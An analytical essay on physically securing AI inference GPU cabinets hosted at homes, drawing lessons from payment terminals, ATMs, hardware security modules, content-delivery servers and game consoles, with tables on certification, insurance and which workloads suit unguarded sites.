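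Payment terminals have protected their stored keys better than the data around them. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined two models common in British shops, each bought online for under $20. One had a switch to detect an opened case and a mesh of fine wires to detect drilling. Both protected their stored keys fairly well, but card details and PINs traveled unencrypted between the customer's card and the terminal. The researchers tapped that line with a bent paperclip on one model and a needle on the other. Both models had passed a Visa evaluation meant to ensure that such an attack would be detected, take over ten hours or cost over $25,000.

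Drimer and colleagues partly blame incentives for the terminals' weak security. Banks approved the terminals and merchants bought them, but cardholders suffered when the terminals failed. A home node has a similar problem, because the operator chooses the cabinet but the tenants' data is at risk. The termin attacks and TEE.fail also exploited a similar technical mistake, since both tapped exposed wires.

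The design of a later payment terminal limited the damage from a mistake. According to daily.dev, a researcher found an open maintenance port on a Worldline terminal that gave full control of its outdated Linux system. But Linux handled only networking and updates, while a separate secure processor handled payments. An operator could likewise keep a node's keys out of its management gateway.

### Cash machines

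Criminals have had more success with cash machines. In an attack called jackpotting, they open the front of the machine with a generic key that anyone can buy, then take out the hard drive. They copy malware onto it or swap in another drive, then restart the machine and make it dispense cash. The FBI's *Increase in Malware Enabled ATM Jackpotting Incidents Across United States* (2026) reports more than 700 cases in 2025, with losses above $20 million, or about $29,000 per case. The US Justice Department puts total losses since 2021 at about $40.73 million, according to The Hacker News (2026).

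An ATM keeps its cash in a safe, but the computer that controls payouts is often behind a much weaker lock. A fleet of identical GPU cabinets that all open with the same key would have the same weakness. For ATMs, the FBI recommends changing the standard locks, encrypting the drives, blocking unknown devices and shutting the machine down automatically when several warning signs appear together. It also suggests a keypad that sounds an alarm if someone opens the maintenance hatch without entering a code. On a GPU node, a different code for each visit would help distinguish a technician from a burglar with a copied key.

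These figures also give a rough attack rate for an unguarded device with something valuable inside. The United States has roughly 450,000 cash machines, so about 0.16% suffered a reported jackpotting in 2025. At that rate, an XFRA node would lose about $250 worth of GPUs a year on average. The comparison is loose because it leaves out other attacks on cash machines, and because cash is easier to spend than a GPU is to sell.

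### Hardware security modules

Banks and cloud companies keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, small computers that use a key on request but don't reveal it. The usual attackers are insiders and thieves who have stolen the whole module. In the United States, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), known as FIPS 140-3, defines four levels of protection. The table's middle column follows summaries by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) and in AMD's *Physical Security* (2024). The last column is an inference, because the standard covers cryptographic modules, not whole server cabinets.

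| Level | Main physical requirements | What a GPU cabinet would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | An ordinary commercial server |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering and an opaque cover | Seals and a closed case, roughly what SPAN describes |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases unprotected secrets when someone opens a cover or door, and resists probing through openings | A switch on every door and panel, and shielded openings for pipes and cables |
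| 4 | Detection over the whole enclosure, and protection against abnormal temperatures, voltages and induced faults | A sensor mesh around the entire cabinet |

Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* describes level 4 as the only level designed for places where nobody can guarantee physical security. A side yard is such a place, though Utimaco makes level 4 modules and so has a reason to recommend them.

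The IBM 4758 was the first module to reach level 4 under an earlier version of the standard. IBM surrounded the electronics with a fine conductive mesh and set everything in a resin that looks and reacts much like the mesh, so an attacker would struggle to separate the two. No successful physical attack on it is publicly known. In 2001, however, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at Cambridge extracted keys by sending it commands that its software accepted.

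A security module can't run a language model, but an operator could keep a module in a guarded building to protect the key that signs updates for the whole fleet. Payment terminal makers already have to use a secure device and involve two people when they sign software. Amazon rents out security modules for roughly $1.50 an hour, or $13,000 a year, which is less than $2 per node a year across 8,000 nodes.

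### Content-delivery servers

Netflix places servers in internet providers' buildings so that popular films don't have to travel far. The provider's staff and anyone who breaks in can reach these servers, but the films on them are encrypted, and the keys needed to watch them come from elsewhere. The server can deliver a film without decrypting it.

Websites are harder to protect this way, because a server needs a secret key to prove that it represents the site. In 2014 the content-delivery company Cloudflare introduced a method that keeps this key on another machine, which handles only the part of the request that needs it. Since 2017 it has also let customers restrict their keys to its most secure data centers.

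No major leak caused by physical tampering with a content-delivery server is publicly known. It helps that these servers are usually in locked equipment rooms and that there is less to steal from them. A GPU node can't use Cloudflare's first method because it has to read the weights and prompts to do its work, but its operator can use the second and choose which sites receive sensitive material.

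### Game consoles and television decoders

The owner of a game console may want to run copied games, and can work on it for months without interruption. Microsoft's first Xbox stored a secret startup key inside one chip but sent it unencrypted to the main processor. In 2002 Andrew Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, built a circuit to tap that connection and read the key. On the PlayStation 3, Sony reused a number that should have been different in every digital signature, which in 2010 let hackers work out the private key it used to sign software.

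Microsoft kept the Xbox One's keys inside the main chip and tried to make an attack cost more than about ten games, or $600. The console was released in 2013, and nobody publicly broke its startup protection for at least ten years. Comparing the cost of an attack with what the attacker would gain is also useful for a GPU marketplace, where a host can tap their computer's memory for under $1,000.

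Satellite television companies also had to defend against their own customers. Pirates reprogrammed the smart cards in DirecTV decoders to unlock every channel. DirecTV sent out an update in many small, harmless-looking pieces, and in January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, it used the assembled program to disable a reported 100,000 pirate cards. Pirates found ways around this, and DirecTV eventually gave its customers new cards. It didn't have to replace the decoders too, because the secrets were on a cheap, replaceable card, whereas the equivalent secret in a GPU node is burned into a $10,000 chip.

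### Why a GPU cabinet is hard to seal

Tamper-evident seals are cheap, but they depend on the person who inspects them. Drimer and colleagues warn that seals are often easy to bypass and have very little value if users don't know what a broken one looks like. An operator could pay technicians to inspect the seals, but a technician who visits once a year might find a broken seal 11 months after someone copied the data.

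A tamper-responding node would act within seconds, but the methods that work for a security module don't scale well to a cabinet with 16 GPUs. A module may use a few tens of watts, so its makers can bury it in resin. An XFRA node uses 12,500 watts and needs pipes to carry the heat away. Every pipe and cable needs a hole in the sensor mesh, and vibration from pumps could set off sensitive detectors. But a sealed liquid cooling loop, unlike fans, doesn't need large air vents that someone could reach through.

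Repairs are probably the bigger obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a node with 16 GPUs would have about one such fault a year. Many faults need only a restart, and home nodes use a different GPU, so technicians might open each node much less often than that. But when one GPU fails, an operator can't throw away all $160,000 worth of GPUs in the node, as it could throw away a small sealed module.

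A more practical design would protect the keys more strongly than the cabinet. A small sealed module would hold the disk's encryption key and have its own battery, so cutting the power couldn't disable it. Tamper switches on the cabinet and both compute modules would make it erase the key. This should be affordable, since even payment terminals contain similar switches and meshes. However, there seems to be no standard tamper-responding cabinet for GPU servers, and so no market price for one.

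Some keys can't be erased, such as the identity key burned into each GPU. *Just Published* (Malone, 2025) reports that version 7.0 of the payment industry's terminal rules now makes an exception for keys that survive tampering, if extracting them destroys the processor that uses them. The terminal must also use forward secrecy, so a stolen key doesn't unlock messages recorded earlier. An operator could apply the same two conditions to its nodes, though nobody has shown that the RTX PRO 6000 meets the first condition.

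### What a node should do when an alarm goes off

*Physical Attack Protection with Human-Secure Virtualization in Data Centers* (Szefer, Jamkhedkar et al., 2012) proposes connecting a building's sensors to the software that runs its servers. If a sensor detects someone near a machine, the software deletes the data, encrypts it or moves it elsewhere before the intruder arrives. As an example of the time available, the paper cites an industry estimate that a person with physical access needs about 60 seconds to take control of a server. The paper describes the design but doesn't test it.

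Szefer and colleagues rate deletion as the least demanding response and moving as the most demanding, though moving is the only one of the three that keeps the data fully available. Sixty seconds is too short to encrypt a large model, since a 1-terabyte file would take more than three minutes at 5 gigabytes a second. If the disk is already encrypted, the node only has to erase a 32-byte key, which takes almost no time and makes the whole disk unreadable.

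The node should overwrite its memory before it switches off, because Drimer and colleagues note that memory chips can keep their contents for seconds or even minutes without power in extreme conditions. At full speed, an RTX PRO 6000 could in theory overwrite its 96 gigabytes in less than a tenth of a second. The 3 terabytes of main memory would take at least a few seconds. With confidential computing on, the node could instead discard the temporary keys that encrypt the memory.

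Moving work should be easier for a home fleet than it was for the data centers of 2012, because other nodes already have copies of the model and only the users' conversations have to move. At 57 megabits a second, a node can send about 430 megabytes in a minute, enough for roughly 70,000 prompts of 1,000 words. It couldn't send all its working notes in that time. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the notes on one 10,000-token conversation take up about 3.3 gigabytes, so the next node would have to rebuild them from the text. SPAN already plans to move work between nodes when the power fails, and could use the same software to respond to an intrusion.

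Operators get less warning of an attack at a house than at a data center, where an intruder must first pass through several doors. In a side yard, the first clear sign of an attack may be the cabinet opening. A camera could warn them earlier, but it would also react to gardeners and children. Szefer and colleagues treat everyone who comes near a machine as a possible attacker. That suits a locked server room, but it would make a home node shut down whenever someone walked past.

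An operator could respond in stages. If the camera sees a person at the cabinet, the fleet manager stops sending private work there. If someone opens the cabinet without a valid code, the node erases its disk key and clears its memory. If someone also opens a compute module, the node stays out of service until it has been inspected, because attestation wouldn't reveal an interposer. Google similarly combines signals before it acts.

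Planned repairs are simpler because the fleet manager can move the work elsewhere and erase the keys the day before, so a dishonest technician finds nothing to copy. The technician could still leave a device behind, which is a reason to send two people or have someone else inspect the repair.

### When a node may restart

After every restart, the node should have to send a fresh attestation report before the fleet manager returns the disk key. The fleet manager should also check why the node restarted. SPAN's panel measures the power supply, and the battery covers short interruptions, so an abrupt restart while the house had power would be suspicious. This check would make it harder for a resident to install an interposer and blame the restart on a power cut.

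A thief could also cut the internet connection and keep the node running on its battery while he worked on it. To limit his time, the fleet manager could issue keys that expire after an hour unless it renews them. A node that stayed offline longer than that would clear its memory and wait to reconnect. Ordinary internet outages would then cause more interruptions, but the encrypted model would still be on the disk, so the node wouldn't have to download it again.

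### Would a home pass a security audit?

Saquella considers SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification a minimum for companies that put AI hardware in homes. Rao and Lander mention neither. The table compares the physical requirements of both certifications with those of FedRAMP, which US agencies use to approve cloud services, and PCI DSS, the card industry's rules for protecting card data. The last column is an inference, since no auditor has published a judgment on a home node.

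| Scheme | What it demands of the site | Could a home node qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The company must restrict physical access to authorized people, but it designs its own controls and an auditor examines them | Possibly, if the auditor accepts a locked and monitored cabinet as the protected area |
| ISO 27001 | The company assesses its risks and chooses suitable controls, from a list that includes secure perimeters, monitoring and protection of equipment kept off its premises | Possibly, for the same reason |
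| FedRAMP | Controlled entrances, checks on who may enter, monitoring and visitor records | Very unlikely, except perhaps for the least sensitive work |
| PCI DSS | Entry controls, cameras or access records kept for three months, and escorted visitors in areas with card data | Unlikely, if the node handles readable card numbers |

A certificate may also cover less than a customer assumes. An operator could get a SOC 2 report that covers its offices and central software but not the nodes. A tenant should check that the report covers the cabinets and describes how the auditor tested them. Vast.ai tenants can avoid the problem by limiting their search to data centers. Small telecom buildings would have a better chance than houses of passing an audit, especially if the owner records who holds a key.

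### Insurance and household contracts

American home insurance commonly limits coverage for business property at the house to a few thousand dollars, often $2,500, which is less than 2% of the value of the GPUs in a node. The coverage may not apply if the operator owns the GPUs, so the operator would need its own policy for the hardware. The household would also need to know who pays if a thief damages the wall or a cooling pipe leaks into the house.

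Commercial policies for data centers also have gaps. Business interruption insurance usually pays only until the owner has restored the damaged site. Wilde (2026), in *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims Difficulty*, points out that customers may have moved their work elsewhere by then, so the operator may keep losing money after the repairs. In a home fleet, the work would move within minutes and the repair might cost little, but news of one copied database could drive away customers across the whole fleet. The law firm Anderson Kill advises data center operators to check that their cyber insurance also covers penalties owed to customers and the cost of investigating an attack.

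SPAN's help page for future hosts doesn't mention theft, damage or insurance. Its partner for the 100-home pilot builds houses to rent out, so the people living beside a node may be tenants who never chose to host it, because their landlord signs the contract. The contract should therefore specify who must report damage, when technicians may enter the yard, and what happens when the residents leave.

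Insurance and contracts can replace a stolen GPU, but they can't make leaked data secret again, and a customer whose data leaks may recover very little money. Cloud contracts often limit compensation to what the customer paid over some period. Under such a limit, an operator would owe someone who had spent $2,000 at most $2,000 for a leaked customer database, however much harm the leak did.

### Matching the work to the site

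An operator should sort work by the most sensitive thing it might contain. It should treat chatbot conversations as personal data from the start, even if the model is public, because nobody knows in advance whether the next user will ask about a recipe or a medical test. Much of the inference that SPAN hopes to sell would probably fall into that category.

The table is the author's inference from the attacks and precedents described so far. No standard classifies work for home nodes in this way. Each row assumes the safeguards in the rows above it.

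| Work | What a breach would expose | Safeguards needed | Suitable unguarded sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering and games | Artwork, game files and perhaps login details | Encrypted disks, separation between tenants, a network apart from the household's, and clearing data after each job | Operators' home nodes; marketplace PCs if the files aren't secret |
| Public models with harmless data | Almost nothing secret, though a host could falsify the answers | Prompt software updates, and random checks of answers on marketplaces | Operators' home nodes and marketplace PCs |
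| Public models with personal data | Prompts, documents, voices and answers | Confidential computing, attestation tied to a list of the operator's machines, no stored prompts, and erasure when the cabinet opens | Operators' home nodes for everyday personal data; a guarded site for medical or legal records |
| Private models | The weights, and possibly the data used to adapt them | Expiring keys, limits on outgoing traffic, inspection after serious alarms, and the model owner's informed consent | Operators' nodes, preferably in locked telecom buildings, and only if the owner could tolerate losing a copy |
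| Closed frontier models | Weights that may have cost over $100 million to train, and the ability to run the model without its safeguards | Guards, controlled entry and a rapid response to alarms, besides the technical protections | None at present |
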